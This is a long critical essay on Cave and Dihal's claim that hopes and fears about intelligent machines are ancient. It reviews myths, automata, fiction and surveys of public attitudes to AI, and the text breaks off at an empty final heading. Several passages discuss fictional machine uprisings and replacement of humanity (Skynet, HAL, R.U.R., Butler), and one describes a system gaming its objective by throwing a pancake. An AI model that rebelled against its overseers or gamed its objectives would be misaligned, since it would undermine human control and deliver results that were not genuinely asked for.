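# Cave and Dihal's "3,000 years of robots": the claim that hopes and fears about intelligent machines are ancient

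## What the 2018 essay says

*The automaton chronicles*, by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, is an essay on the history of stories about intelligent machines. *Nature* published it on 26 July 2018, over three pages of its Books and Arts section. Online, the same text is titled *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines* and subtitled "3,000 years of robots". Cave and Dihal argue that people have attached hopes and fears to human-like machines since Homer, and that these hopes and fears are closely linked.

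Cave was then executive director of Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Dihal was a postdoctoral researcher on the centre's AI Narratives project. The centre ran the project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the project aimed to find out how popular culture portrays AI and how those portrayals affect the public, AI researchers and governments. An AI narrative here is any portrayal, in fiction or non-fiction, of a machine to which the teller attributes intelligence.

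The historian E. R. Truitt, whose work on medieval machines Cave and Dihal draw on, defines automata as "actually or apparently self-moving manufactured objects" (Truitt (2010), in *The Garden of Earthly Delights*), so the term includes a figure with a man hidden inside it. "Robot" is a much newer word. Riskin (2016), in *Frolicsome Engines*, explains that the Czech writer Karel Čapek formed it from *robota*, "drudgery" or "servitude", for the artificial workers in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* Anyone who speaks of a Greek or medieval robot is therefore applying a modern word to an earlier period.

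### The tale of Descartes's daughter

Cave and Dihal open with a story about the French philosopher René Descartes, whose daughter Francine died of scarlet fever at five. Distraught, Descartes has a clockwork Francine made that walks and talks. When Queen Christina invites him to Sweden in 1649, he takes it on the ship, hidden in a casket. Suspicious sailors force the casket open, the mechanical child sits up, and the horrified crew throw it into the sea. Cave and Dihal call the story "probably apocryphal" and use it to illustrate both hope and fear. The builder hopes to overcome a natural limit, in this case death, and the unnatural result terrifies other people.

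Cave and Dihal call the story of Descartes's automaton Francine "apocryphal", but they could have been firmer. Francine was his real daughter, and there is no good evidence that he ever built an automaton. Descartes died in 1650, and the earliest known version of the story appeared in 1699, in a book of anecdotes by the Carthusian monk Bonaventure d'Argonne. He gave it as hearsay from a "very zealous Cartesian" who wanted to protect Descartes's good name after a 1691 biography said he had fathered Francine outside marriage. The Cartesian claimed that there had never been a daughter, only a machine that Descartes built to prove that animals have no souls, and that his enemies had turned it into a scandal.

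The 1699 version is also very short. A ship's captain opens the case, sees the thing move, takes it for a devil and throws it overboard. The fear in the story is therefore old, but the hope of defeating death comes from writers of the twentieth century and later, who added the grieving father, the voyage to Sweden and the doll that sits up.

### From obedient servants to rebels

The essay's history starts with the *Iliad*, in which the smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens with understanding and speech. Cave and Dihal call this "arguably" the oldest known story of something approximating AI. They add Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete, and the real mechanical theatre of the engineer Hero of Alexandria. They conclude that the Greeks mostly attached "straightforward hopes" to humanoid machines, such as a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Truitt, in *Surveillance,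 Companionship, and Entertainment*, reads the ancient examples in much the same way, as machines that serve gods or powerful humans and lack autonomy even when they are sentient.

Cave and Dihal write that as Greek influence declined in the first centuries AD, the West lost the skill of making automata for about a thousand years, "along with the aspirations associated with them". Craftsmen in Byzantium and the Arab world preserved the skill. Around 850 the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, published a *Book of Ingenious Devices* that included a water-powered organ. Western Christians came to associate automata with an "infidel" East and viewed them with awe and suspicion.

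Truitt agrees that nobody in the Latin West could build these machines until the late thirteenth century. The aspirations, however, seem to have survived. An Old French version of the *Aeneid* from about 1160 has a golden archer guarding a warrior queen's tomb. In the *Roman de Troie*, another Old French romance, four androids patrol the Trojan court and watch for lapses in dress, manners and even thought. These are recognisably the Greek hopes for a tireless guard and a perfect servant.

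When Western automata did appear, at the château of Hesdin in what is now northern France, their purpose was to amuse. Cave and Dihal describe mechanical beasts and androids, commissioned by the Count of Artois, that scolded or soaked guests. This description combines two phases of the park's history. Count Robert II began the park while he was regent in Sicily, from 1285 to 1292, and had its automata built after his return, in the 1290s. Truitt thinks he very likely saw or heard of Muslim pleasure gardens in Sicily. His park had fountains, an organ worked by bellows and groups of mechanical monkeys on a bridge. His daughter Mahaut had the monkeys' badger skins regularly replaced, and horns were added in 1314. The soakings, beatings and insults came with Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy, who overhauled the park in the middle of the fifteenth century. Riskin quotes from a list of the later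 devices, which included a lectern with a book of ballads that blackened and then drenched anyone who tried to read it. The machines that interacted with guests are therefore some 150 years younger than Cave and Dihal imply.

In Cave and Dihal's account, darker themes emerge at the same time. Great medieval scholars, such as the English friar Roger Bacon and the German friar Albertus Magnus, were rumoured to have bronze heads that could answer any question. The stories end with the head being destroyed, "sometimes by people who mistrust it". Cave and Dihal read them as warnings against the hubris of seizing a power that no mortal should have, and as forerunners of *Frankenstein*.

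The dates are a difficulty here, because Bacon and Albertus lived in the thirteenth century but the stories about their talking heads are later. Truitt places the Albertus stories in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Breeze (1988), in *Roger Bacon's Head of Brass*, found that storytellers attributed the head to several others, including Virgil and the bishop Robert Grosseteste, and that the link with Bacon flourished only from the mid-sixteenth century. Molland (2016), in *Roger Bacon as Magician*, quotes an earlier manuscript that describes Bacon's marvels but has no talking head. In it, Bacon condenses air into a bridge across the sea and makes two wonderful mirrors at Oxford, which the university breaks because they keep the students from their books.

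Not all the plots carry the moral either. In a 1373 version of the Albertus legend, a monk smashes the speaking statue because he thinks it is an evil idol, but the narrator has already told the reader that no diabolical art went into it, so the fault is the monk's ignorance. In the prose tale *The Famous History of Friar Bacon* (LEMDO digital edition), nobody attacks the head. Bacon wants it to speak so that he can build a brass wall around England. After watching it for three weeks, he leaves his servant Miles on guard and falls asleep. The head says "Time is", half an hour later "Time was", and after another half hour "Time is past", then falls down and breaks. Miles does not think any of this worth waking Bacon for. Bacon is furious at the lost opportunity but shows no remorse for building the head. He does repent later in the book, but over a magic glass that shows distant events, after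 two young men look into it and kill each other.

Cave and Dihal leave out the story that best fits their reading. In the 1120s the historian William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II, had cast a head that answered yes-or-no questions. As Falk (2025) retells it in *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries*, the head assures Gerbert that he will not die before singing mass in Jerusalem. He then sings mass in a Roman church known as "Jerusalem", falls ill, and on his deathbed acknowledges Satan as his master. This story of punished hubris is more than a century and a half older than the machines at Hesdin. The suspicion that Cave and Dihal describe did exist, but it began before the thirteenth-century revival.

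Cave and Dihal write that automata spread through churches and gardens as objects of wonder from the Renaissance on, and that Descartes's view of living things as complex machines inspired makers to imitate life more closely. Jacques de Vaucanson's Digesting Duck of 1739 had more than 400 moving parts in each wing and appeared to eat, drink and defecate, but it digested nothing, and its droppings were pellets loaded beforehand. According to Stanford University, a careful observer realised in 1783 that the duck was partly a fraud.

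The other famous fraud was the Mechanical Turk, a life-sized chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in 1770. A strong human player hid in the cabinet. Cave and Dihal write that many people suspected a hoax but that nobody could quite work out the trick until a "revelatory article" in 1857. That date is much too late. History of Information's *Von Kempelen "Invents" the Chess-Playing Turk* credits the English engineer Robert Willis with the first detailed scientific explanation. The Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore records that Mouret, a French player who had worked for the exhibitor, gave the secret to a Paris magazine in 1834. The Lost Museum Archive's *Automaton Chess Player, 1770* mentions an American newspaper exposé of 1837. A fire destroyed the machine in 1854. The 1857 article, reprinted in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*, gives an insider's account of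 a secret that the Turk's last owners had kept "half in jest".

Cave and Dihal use the duck and the Turk to show awe mingling with a fear of deception. Riskin thinks people no doubt knew that the Turk was a hoax but found it fascinating because it dramatised the question of whether a machine could reason. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a machine could calculate but could not play chess, because it would have to respond to its opponent's moves. Spectators who guessed that a man was inside the Turk may have been curious or amused, but it is hard to call them afraid.

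Cave and Dihal take their example of outright horror from fiction. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), Nathanael falls for the beautiful Olimpia, and the discovery that she is an automaton "drives him to suicide". Truitt's slightly more careful summary is that he goes insane and, eventually, to his death. The automaton may not be the story's main source of dread. Sigmund Freud drew attention away from Olimpia and towards the mythical Sand-Man, who tears out children's eyes, according to *Why we like a good robot story*, a 2020 Oxford University Press post for Cave and Dihal's later book.

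Cave and Dihal discuss revolt last. They connect it with the production line, revolution and mechanised warfare, the setting in which Čapek wrote of robots destroying their creators. They call rebellion "the most potent of all our AI fears" and trace it through the murderous computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the defence network Skynet in the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* (1999) and *Ex Machina* (2015). Friendly machines, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*, appear alongside the rebellious ones.

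### Three claims and a paradox

It is easy to come away from all this with a single impression, that people have always felt this way about robots. Cave and Dihal in fact make three claims, which need different evidence:

- **Age.** People were already imagining intelligent machines in antiquity.
- **Change.** Attitudes to such machines shifted over time, from simple hopes to suspicion, fear of deception and finally fear of revolt.
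- **Paradox.** The hopes themselves produce the fears.

The online title conveys only the claim about age, and it suggests more continuity than the text supports. So does an early sentence about the hopes and fears of "nearly three millennia". Cave and Dihal say the Greek machines inspired mostly hope and the fears grew later. The title's 3,000 years is also rounded up, since the eighth century BC was roughly 2,700 to 2,800 years before 2018. For about a thousand of those years, they say, the West had lost the art of making automata.

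The paradox is the most interesting of the three claims, and Cave and Dihal give it only a paragraph. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People want tools that can do everything a person can do, and more. They want perfect oracles, servants, soldiers and lovers.
2. A machine can fill these roles only if it has intellect and agency, which means a mind of its own, and one superior to its owner's.
3. A being with a mind of its own can judge an order and refuse it.
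4. The owner still expects it to serve.

Cave and Dihal leave the third step implicit and go straight from superior minds to HAL and Skynet. They say the trouble lies in the desire for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". On this view, a machine can rebel without being broken, because the qualities that made it worth building also let it rebel.

This works well for stories of revolt but much less well for the earlier fears. The duck had no mind, and Olimpia disturbs Nathanael because she turns out not to have one. The monk who smashed Albertus's statue was afraid of idolatry rather than revolt.

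The Greek material is an even more awkward fit. Hephaestus's handmaidens have the understanding, speech and skill that the second step requires, yet they go on helping him in his forge. If wishing for a clever servant were enough to produce the fear of a disobedient one, the fear should be about as old as the wish. Cave and Dihal could answer that the tension was there from the start but only factories and revolutions brought it out. That is plausible, but it makes the paradox a point about the idea of an intelligent servant, and that point would be just as good if Čapek had been the first person to think of one.

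## Whether the ancient stories support the claim

The claim that these hopes and fears are ancient rests largely on five lines of the *Iliad* (18.417–421). The sea-goddess Thetis has come to Hephaestus to ask for new armour for her son Achilles. Hephaestus is lame, and as he walks over to greet her, golden attendants hurry to support him. Homer says only that they look like living girls, that they have *noos* (mind, or sense), a voice and strength, and that they have learned their skills from the gods.

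Readers who disagree about whether these attendants are machines often apply different tests, such as whether somebody made them, whether a mechanism moves them, or whether they have minds.

### Made, moved and minded

Somebody almost certainly made the attendants, since they are golden figures in a smith's house, though Homer does not describe the work. They also have minds, and David Lloyd Dusenbury, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Did Homer dream of androids?*, stresses that they can speak, which no other device on Olympus does. But Homer mentions no mechanism, such as joints, wheels or a source of power, and Dusenbury points out that Homer has no word for "machine" either.

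Some forty lines earlier, Hephaestus is making twenty tripods, three-legged stands for his hall. He has put golden wheels under them so that they can roll to the gods' assembly and back *automatoi*, "of their own accord", and he is now riveting on the handles. Homer mentions working parts only for the tripods and minds only for the attendants, so it takes a modern reader to combine the two into a robot.

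The other ancient marvels give equally mixed results:

| Marvel | Made, not born? | Moved by a mechanism? | Has a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden attendants (*Iliad*) | Yes, by implication | None described | Yes |
| Wheeled tripods (*Iliad*) | Yes | Wheels, but nothing to drive them | None mentioned |
| Gold and silver watchdogs (*Odyssey*) | Yes | Homer never shows them moving | Yes |
| Phaeacian ships (*Odyssey*) | Yes | Human rowers | Yes |
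| Talos, bronze guardian of Crete | Versions differ | A vein of divine fluid | Yes |
| Hero's puppet theatre | Yes | Yes | No |

The dogs and the ships belong to the Phaeacians, the people who take Odysseus home. Their king, Alcinous, says that his ships need no pilots or steering oars because they know every city and can read men's minds. In *Did Homer invent A.I.?*, an article for the Hellenic Society, the classicist Genevieve Liveley compares the ships to driverless vehicles with satellite navigation. The ships do steer themselves, but they need 52 young men to row them.

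Talos is the hardest case. The classicist Adrienne Mayor, in *Talos, Pandora, and the Trojan Horse as Products of Technology*, describes him as a bronze robot that Hephaestus built. In her version, a single tube filled with ichor, the fluid in the gods' veins, ran from his head to his foot and was sealed by a bolt at the ankle. Medea, the sorceress travelling with Jason and the Argonauts, persuaded Talos to let Jason remove the bolt, and he collapsed. This Talos sounds very like a machine. In Apollonius's *Argonautica*, the third-century BC poem that Cave and Dihal cite, he is instead the last of a race of bronze men born from ash trees, and only a thin skin closes the vein. Medea bewitches him, and he grazes his ankle on a rock. Two vase paintings from the fifth century BC are better evidence for Mayor's version, since they show Medea or Jason at his ankle with a tool. Mayor also credits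 Hesiod, a poet of about Homer's time, with the first description of Talos, but Talos does not appear in the poem she names, the *Works and Days*.

Hero's theatre is the only one of the six that is unquestionably a machine. Hero wrote instructions for building it in the first century AD. A weight sinks as grain runs out from under it, pulling a cord wound round an axle. None of his devices survives, but as Clara Bosak-Schroeder explains in *The Religious Life of Greek Automata*, modern reconstructions show that they would have worked. His figures have no minds, but he wanted them to look alive and told builders to hide the mechanism. For example, his bronze animal that slurps from a cup seems thirsty only because the pipe inside it is hidden.

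None of the six passes all three tests. Cave and Dihal write that the Greek fictions "were grounded in reality", and cite Hero and a mechanical dolphin and eagle at the Olympic Games two centuries before the *Argonautica*. Devices like these could have influenced Apollonius, but they could not have influenced Homer, who lived about three centuries before the Olympic dolphin and eight before Hero.

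### Where classicists disagree

The scholars who see continuity do not all use the same test. Mayor looks at how the figures were made, and argues that the Greeks thought of Talos and Pandora as products of craft, built with familiar tools and materials, rather than as lifeless objects that a god brought to life by magic. Liveley and Sam Thomas (2020) look at how intelligent the machines are. Their *Homer's Intelligent Machines*, the first chapter of a history of AI narratives that Cave and Dihal edited with Sarah Dillon, ranks Homer's devices from weak to strong machine intelligence and places the golden attendants towards the strong end. Truitt bases the link on the work the machines do, describing them as artificial slaves, thousands of years before Čapek. Alessandro Giardini makes the strongest claim. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2025), reviewing the essay collection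 *Artificial Intelligence in Greek and Roman Epic*, he holds that Homer's automata "meet the prerequisites for being considered harbingers" of today's AI.

Mayor's test is very broad. Buozis (2020), in *Review of Gods and Robots*, calls her definition of technology "rather capacious". A more awkward problem appears in Bosak-Schroeder's 2019 review of *Gods and Robots*, Mayor's book, which Cave and Dihal drew on before it was published. Greek and Etruscan gems show the Titan Prometheus hammering together a human skeleton. If the gods manufactured people too, being "made, not born" may not have distinguished Talos from anyone else.

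The anachronism objection is that using words such as "robot" and "AI" reads modern ideas into ancient texts. Sylvia Berryman, a historian of ancient philosophy, put it most sharply in a 2009 passage quoted by Bosak-Schroeder, calling it "a priori unreasonable to expect mechanical conceptions before the development of mechanics". The Greeks developed mechanics as a discipline only from the fourth century BC, and engineers in Alexandria began writing treatises on automata around the third. Homer's audience may have seen a self-moving tripod, which looks like engineering to us, as something only a god could make.

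Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody can imagine a device before the technology for it exists, as Bosak-Schroeder points out. But she agrees with Berryman about Homer, and adds evidence that the Greeks themselves made the same mistake. An ancient commentator on the tripods wrote that Hephaestus clearly "knows mechanics", using a word for the discipline that did not exist in Homer's day. She is less firm in her later review of Mayor, because Talos's bolt persuaded her that some Greeks could have taken the tripods for mechanisms too, even if they didn't understand them and only assumed that somebody did.

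In *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, Martin Devecka (2013) looks at the fourth century BC, for which there is more evidence. Aristotle compared a developing embryo to self-moving puppets. The comic writer Philippus said that the legendary statues of the craftsman Daedalus moved because they had quicksilver inside them. Devecka also asks why Hephaestus would put wheels on his tripods if he could simply enchant their feet. He concludes that automata seemed plausible to Athenians of that period, although at least one writer, Palaephatus, denied that a statue could walk. If Devecka is right, people could read Homer's marvels as machines some four centuries after Homer, which is still very early.

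Other readings avoid the choice between magic and mechanics. Maria Gerolemou, in Archaeology's *The Science of Homer* (2026), treats Hephaestus's creations as imitations of natural forces. In her reading, once he has made them they run on their own power, much as a flower blooms, and he no longer controls them. His lack of control seems doubtful for the tripods, which go to the gods' assembly "at his wish" in the translation on Perseus.

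The best guide to where the field stands is *Futures Past* (Cuomo 2026), a review of three recent essay collections on ancient technology. Serafina Cuomo, a historian of ancient science at Cambridge, reports that Ahuvia Kahane and Ruth Bielfeldt both warn against treating Hephaestus's creations as cyborgs, and she calls this an "unusual note of dissent". Bielfeldt doubts that early Greek poetry draws a hard line between the self and the world of things. If it does not, a golden girl who thinks is less exceptional than she seems to us. Brett Rogers decides that whether the Phaeacian dogs are artificial intelligence is "the wrong question", and compares them unfavourably with Argos, Odysseus's real dog. The sceptics are a minority in these books, but that is weak evidence about classicists in general, since people who think the subject is an anachronism are unlikely to write for a volume with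 "artificial intelligence" in its title.

Cuomo is surprised that the three books say so little about slavery, and thinks the evidence that the Greeks equated automata with slaves is "quite strong". The main text is Aristotle's *Politics*, where he writes that if every tool could do its own work, like Daedalus's statues or Hephaestus's tripods, shuttles would weave by themselves and masters would need no slaves. He also calls the slave a living tool. Devecka thinks Athenians made sense of automata through slavery, because they already knew what it was to own something that moved, understood orders and worked.

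The strongest support for Cave and Dihal's claim seems to me to be that Greeks of the eighth century BC imagined made beings with minds that did a servant's work, and that by the fourth century Aristotle was treating self-moving tools as substitutes for slaves. This evidence holds whether or not the stories describe a mechanism. Cave and Dihal's phrase for the golden handmaidens, "something approximating AI", is fair, but "3,000 years of robots" is not a fair description if a robot has to be a machine.

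### How old the fear is

Cave and Dihal find mostly hope in the Greek stories. Cuomo finds plenty of warnings, and lists Pandora, Talos and a pair of fire-breathing bronze bulls as "cyborgs running amok". Mayor argues in *Tyrants and Robots in Ancient Greece* (History Today) that Hephaestus's devices are harmless only while they stay in heaven. Which side is right depends on whether the fear in question is of a dangerous device, a servant that rebels, or a successor that replaces humanity.

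Fear of a dangerous device is as old as the hopes. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, from around 700 BC, Zeus wants revenge on humans for accepting stolen fire. He has Hephaestus make a beautiful woman, Pandora, and the other gods give her charm, persuasiveness and a deceitful nature. She goes to earth as a bride and opens a jar of miseries. Not everyone would include her in a history of robots, and as late as 2013 Devecka wrote that no one had ever taken her for an automaton. But if the golden attendants count because Hephaestus made them, so does Pandora, and the Greek stories then express fear as well as hope.

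But "running amok" is the wrong description, because the artificial beings in these stories do what their masters want. Pandora does exactly what Zeus wants. Talos throws rocks at strangers because his job is to guard Crete. The bulls belong to King Aeetes, who hopes they will burn Jason to death. In History Today, Mayor notes that the deadly machines of myth belong to tyrants, and she adds a historical case in which the person to fear is the ruler who controls the machine. Nabis, who ruled Sparta from 207 to 192 BC, reportedly had a mechanical copy of his wife Apega with iron spikes hidden under its clothes. When a guest refused to hand over his property, Nabis worked the levers and the figure hugged him.

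The nearest thing to a loss of control is the army that springs up when Jason sows a field with dragon's teeth. These warriors attack whatever is closest and nobody can call them off, so Jason throws a stone among them and they kill one another. However, they grow out of the soil rather than being built.

Stories from China and India show that interest in such beings was not only Greek. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist book compiled around the fourth century AD, a craftsman presents King Mu with a performer who sings, dances and then flirts with the royal concubines. According to a *Washington Post* review reposted by Circo del Herrero, the king is furious until the craftsman reveals that the performer is artificial. He takes it apart to show leather, wood, glue and lacquer, and when the king has the heart removed, the performer can no longer speak. This figure comes closer to passing all three tests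 than anything in Homer. Discovering that it is artificial calms the king, which is the opposite of the discovery's effect in "The Sandman".

Buddhist legends tell of mechanical warriors that guard the Buddha's relics. They are weaker evidence for an independent tradition, because in the stories the invention comes from the Greek-speaking world. In one version that Truitt describes, a young man travels there in disguise and steals the secret from the automaton makers. The *Lokapannatti*, which Mayor uses, dates from the eleventh or twelfth century and places the makers in the "kingdom of Rome", according to Bosak-Schroeder's review. Another Buddhist tale has an artificial serving girl who fools a visiting artist. Anxiety about being deceived by an automaton is therefore older than the eighteenth century, where Cave and Dihal place it.

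None of these beings turns on its owner. LaGrandeur (2013), in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today*, traces doubts about whether artificial slaves could be controlled back to Greek sources, and names Aristotle as the first to discuss their uses. Aristotle mentions only the advantages, but Plato comes closer to expressing the doubt. In the *Meno*, he has Socrates joke that Daedalus's statues run off like fugitive slaves unless tied down, a passage that Richard Seaford examines in one of the books Cuomo reviews. Socrates is making a point about true opinions, which also slip away unless secured with reasons, and his statues only escape, without attacking anybody.

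Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD, tells the story that became "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". A man uses a spell to make a pestle fetch water but does not know how to stop it. He chops it in two, and both halves fetch water. The artificial servant in this ancient story is out of its master's control because it keeps following his order. LaGrandeur finds a related unease in early modern stories, where a master who acts through artificial servants extends his own powers but also risks being displaced by them.

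Open defiance begins with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), where the creature tells Victor Frankenstein, "You are my creator, but I am your master". Victor never meant him to be a servant, so this is not quite a slave revolt. The novel also contains an early form of the fear of replacement. Victor destroys the creature's unfinished female companion because he imagines the pair breeding "a race of devils" that could threaten humanity's existence.

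Samuel Butler applied that fear to machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). Butler read Darwin while living in New Zealand, and on 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines". He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

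This would not require a revolt. Butler expected the machines to treat people well for as long as they depended on them for food, repairs and offspring, but he could also imagine a time when machines would reproduce without help. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he was gloomier, and described machines as parasites that exploit people's preference for material gain. Homer and Hesiod probably could not have had this worry, because it depends on the idea that one species can evolve and displace another, and on factories in which machines already made machines.

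Čapek's *R.U.R.* combined revolt and replacement in 1920. As Taylor and Dorin recount, a factory mass-produces robots as cheap workers, without feelings or the ability to reproduce. One of its scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise up. The besieged humans can bargain only with the secret formula for the robots' living material, without which the robots will die out. The fear that Cave and Dihal call the most potent is thus about a century old in this form, or about two centuries old if one starts from *Frankenstein*.

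Neither *Frankenstein* nor Čapek's play is about machines in the usual sense. Frankenstein's creature is made of parts from corpses and slaughtered animals, and Čapek's robots are biochemical. If the lack of a mechanism rules out Homer's golden attendants, it also rules out Čapek's play, which gave robots their name. Butler, by contrast, wrote about actual machinery.

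## How the authors classified and measured hopes and fears

The 2018 essay explains the link between hope and fear mainly through servants who rebel. Seven months later, Cave and Dihal extended the idea to other hopes in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), draws on 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts what people imagine about AI into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear it can turn into:

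- immortality, the hope for a much longer life, and inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity and becoming more machine than human
- ease, the hope for a life free of work, and obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant
- gratification, the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires, and alienation, the fear that people will no longer need one another
- dominance, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and uprising, the fear that it will turn against them

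In this scheme, control determines whether the hope or the fear in a pair prevails. For example, the hope for ease is paired with the fear of obsolescence. A loom that runs by itself can give a weaver free time only if it weaves well without her, but then nobody has a reason to pay her for weaving. If she owns the loom, she can sell the cloth and spend the day as she likes, but if her employer owns it, she loses her job. Aristotle's self-moving shuttles would likewise give the master ease by making the slave unnecessary.

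The loom stays under human control, though, and the weaver's fate depends on who controls it. In an uprising, no one controls the machines. The 2018 essay's paradox about servants with minds of their own accounts for an uprising, but not for the weaver's lost job or for someone who stops seeing human friends because an artificial one is so agreeable. "Control" therefore covers at least two questions here, whether anyone controls the machine and who does.

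The 300 works can show that all four pairs occur. To work out how common each pair is, or whether there are only four, the works would have to be representative of what people have written about AI, and the paper's abstract gives no rule for choosing them. Peiro, Loup and Aroles, by contrast, used the Internet Movie Database to identify all the films dealing with AI, 113 in total, so it is possible to count how often a theme appears in them.

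### The British survey

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about the pairs. Their 1,078 respondents came from an online panel that the market research firm GfK managed for the BBC, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or were not sure, answered no further questions, so the results below come from roughly 900 people.

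Respondents saw all eight hopes and fears as one-sentence statements, in random order and without labels. They indicated which ones they had heard before, then rated from 1 to 10 how concerned or excited each made them and how likely they thought it was to come true. The percentages count only ratings at the ends of these scales, 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

| Statement, in brief | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
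|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
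| Alienation: we prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern, and immortality only just.

Cave and colleagues overstate some of their results. They write that most respondents thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising were likely, but none of the four reaches 50% in their table. They also conclude that most people see downsides even in utopian portrayals of AI, but concern about the four hopes ranged from 13% to 34%. The average scores are odd too, since gratification averages 6 out of 10, slightly on the excited side, even though nearly three times as many people were concerned about it as excited.

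The uprising figures are the easiest to misread. The statement was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which does not mention revolt or harm. This wording is closer to Samuel Butler's prediction about humanity's successors than to Čapek's robots. The 30% who thought it likely did not necessarily expect machines to attack anyone.

The survey doesn't show where people got these ideas either. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and the titles they gave were all films or television series. More men than women had heard of the uprising idea, 48% against 39%. Cave and colleagues suggest that this may be because science fiction was aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history.

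### Whether the answers support the pairs

The survey is better evidence of general unease than of the pairing of hopes with fears. Cave and colleagues think it supports both, partly because respondents had heard of each hope about as often as the matching fear. This is true of ease and obsolescence, which 53% and 55% had heard of. But dominance and uprising are 14 points apart, and dominance is closer to alienation than to uprising. The four statements in the other two pairs all fall between 13% and 20%, so they would look well matched in any pairing.

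The two best-known statements are a paired hope and fear, and so are the next two. This would happen only once in 35 times if the eight statements were paired at random, so the pattern isn't meaningless. The paired statements probably share a topic, such as work, that people either hear about or don't. But people can hear about both sides of a topic without seeing that the hope leads to the fear. The totals also don't show whether the same people recognised both halves of a pair.

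Dominance and gratification are supposed to be hopes, yet both drew more concern than excitement. Cave and colleagues infer that many people see the same underlying scenario behind a hope and its corresponding fear, and react to it "according to their predispositions, regardless of how it is framed". But framing made a large difference in the results for ease and obsolescence. Concern was 13% when the statement had computers doing more tasks for us, and 51% when it had machines replacing us.

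The concern about the other two hopes also has simpler explanations. The dominance statement is about weapons, and Cave and colleagues accept that powerful new weapons may worry people whichever country owns them. The gratification statement describes a friend "ready to meet our every desire", which some respondents may have found creepy. Anyone who dislikes AI in general would also be concerned about most of the statements, paired or not.

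Cave and colleagues meant obsolescence to be mainly about jobs and alienation to be about personal relationships, but they admit that their obsolescence statement mentions "jobs, relationships and socialising". Concern was 51% for both statements, and this wording makes it impossible to tell how much of the concern about obsolescence was about jobs.

### Change over time

Unlike a single survey, newspaper articles can test the essay's claim that attitudes changed, at least for recent decades. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked any hopes and concerns from a fixed list.

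Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the frequency of individual fears changed a lot. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high by the 2010s as in the 1980s. Articles became less likely to describe AI as good for work and, towards the end of the period, much more likely to describe it as bad for work. The worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, at the start of a slump in the field.

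The rise in fear of losing control is based on only 231 mentions in the collection, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. However, they found a similar trend in posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. Some of the worry was also about real research rather than fiction. In 2009 the newspaper reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit work that might lead to a loss of human control.

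Newspaper coverage of AI seems to have increased and become more negative since the launch of ChatGPT, according to a study of headlines cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Recent polls are harder to compare with the British survey. Ipsos interviewed over 23,000 adults in 32 countries for surveys that Stanford University used in its 2025 AI Index, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*. Ipsos tracks opinions of AI in general rather than responses to the eight statements, so its results can't show whether more people in Britain now fear an uprising.

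Gabriel Recchia's study of English-language films and television is more useful for understanding ideas about control than for tracing change over time. It is the last of 16 chapters in *AI Narratives* (2020), which begins with Liveley and Thomas on Homer, moves era by era to modernism, and then turns to modern themes. According to Henrickson's (2020) review of the book, Recchia used computational methods and found that the word "control" was prevalent in references to AI. Many of the uses expressed a fear that humans or machines would lose control.

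This supports Cave and Dihal's emphasis on control. But Recchia points out that on screen, people lose control of machines through haywire circuits and rebellion, while the real failures he describes come from systems following instructions in unintended ways. In his example, a system throws a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. That failure is closer to Lucian's pestle, which kept fetching water, than to Skynet's rebellion.

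The book gave Henrickson the impression that imagined uses of intelligent machines have changed little over time. This is compatible with the newspaper results, because the ideas can stay much the same while the amount of worry rises and falls.

### Beyond English-language stories

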